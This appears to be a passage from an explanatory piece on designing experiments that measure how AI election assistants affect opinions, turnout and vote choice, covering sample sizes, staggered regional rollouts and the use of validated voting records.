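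This design needs many more participants when uptake is low. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers need about 1,100 people per group to detect a 3-point effect when everyone in the treatment group uses the assistant and nobody in the control group does. If encouragement raises use by 20 percentage points, they need 25 times as many, or about 27,000 per group. If an advertisement gets 0.9 percent of people to talk to a chatbot, they need about 14 million per group.

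A staggered rollout can also capture effects that people pass on to each other. A company that plans to introduce an election assistant everywhere could draw lots to decide which regions get it first, and researchers could compare those regions with the ones still waiting. Drawing lots matters because a company choosing the order itself might start in places where people are younger or more interested in politics. Regions should be large enough to contain most conversations between neighbours, but larger regions mean fewer observations.

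Even a nationwide rollout would be too small to reliably detect small effects on an election. If the change in a party's vote share since the last election has a standard deviation of 3 points across counties, an experiment with all of the roughly 3,100 American counties could reliably detect effects of about 0.3 points or more. An experiment with the 50 states could reliably detect only effects of about 2.4 points or more. Neither experiment could reliably detect an effect of 0.12 points.

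Researchers could use validated voting records instead of people's own accounts of whether they voted. American states record who voted, though not for whom, so researchers can check turnout even for participants who never answer the final survey. They need about 39,000 people per group to detect a one-percentage-point change in turnout when half of the people vote. Measuring vote choice requires either a private survey or random assignment of whole precincts, the smallest areas for which officials report results.

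Researchers could combine these methods by encouraging people in randomly chosen precincts to use an assistant, then checking turnout in the voting records and vote shares in the official results. They should test the assistant's accuracy beforehand and keep its instructions neutral. Giving voters a deliberately slanted assistant would measure persuasion more directly, but it could change the election's outcome.
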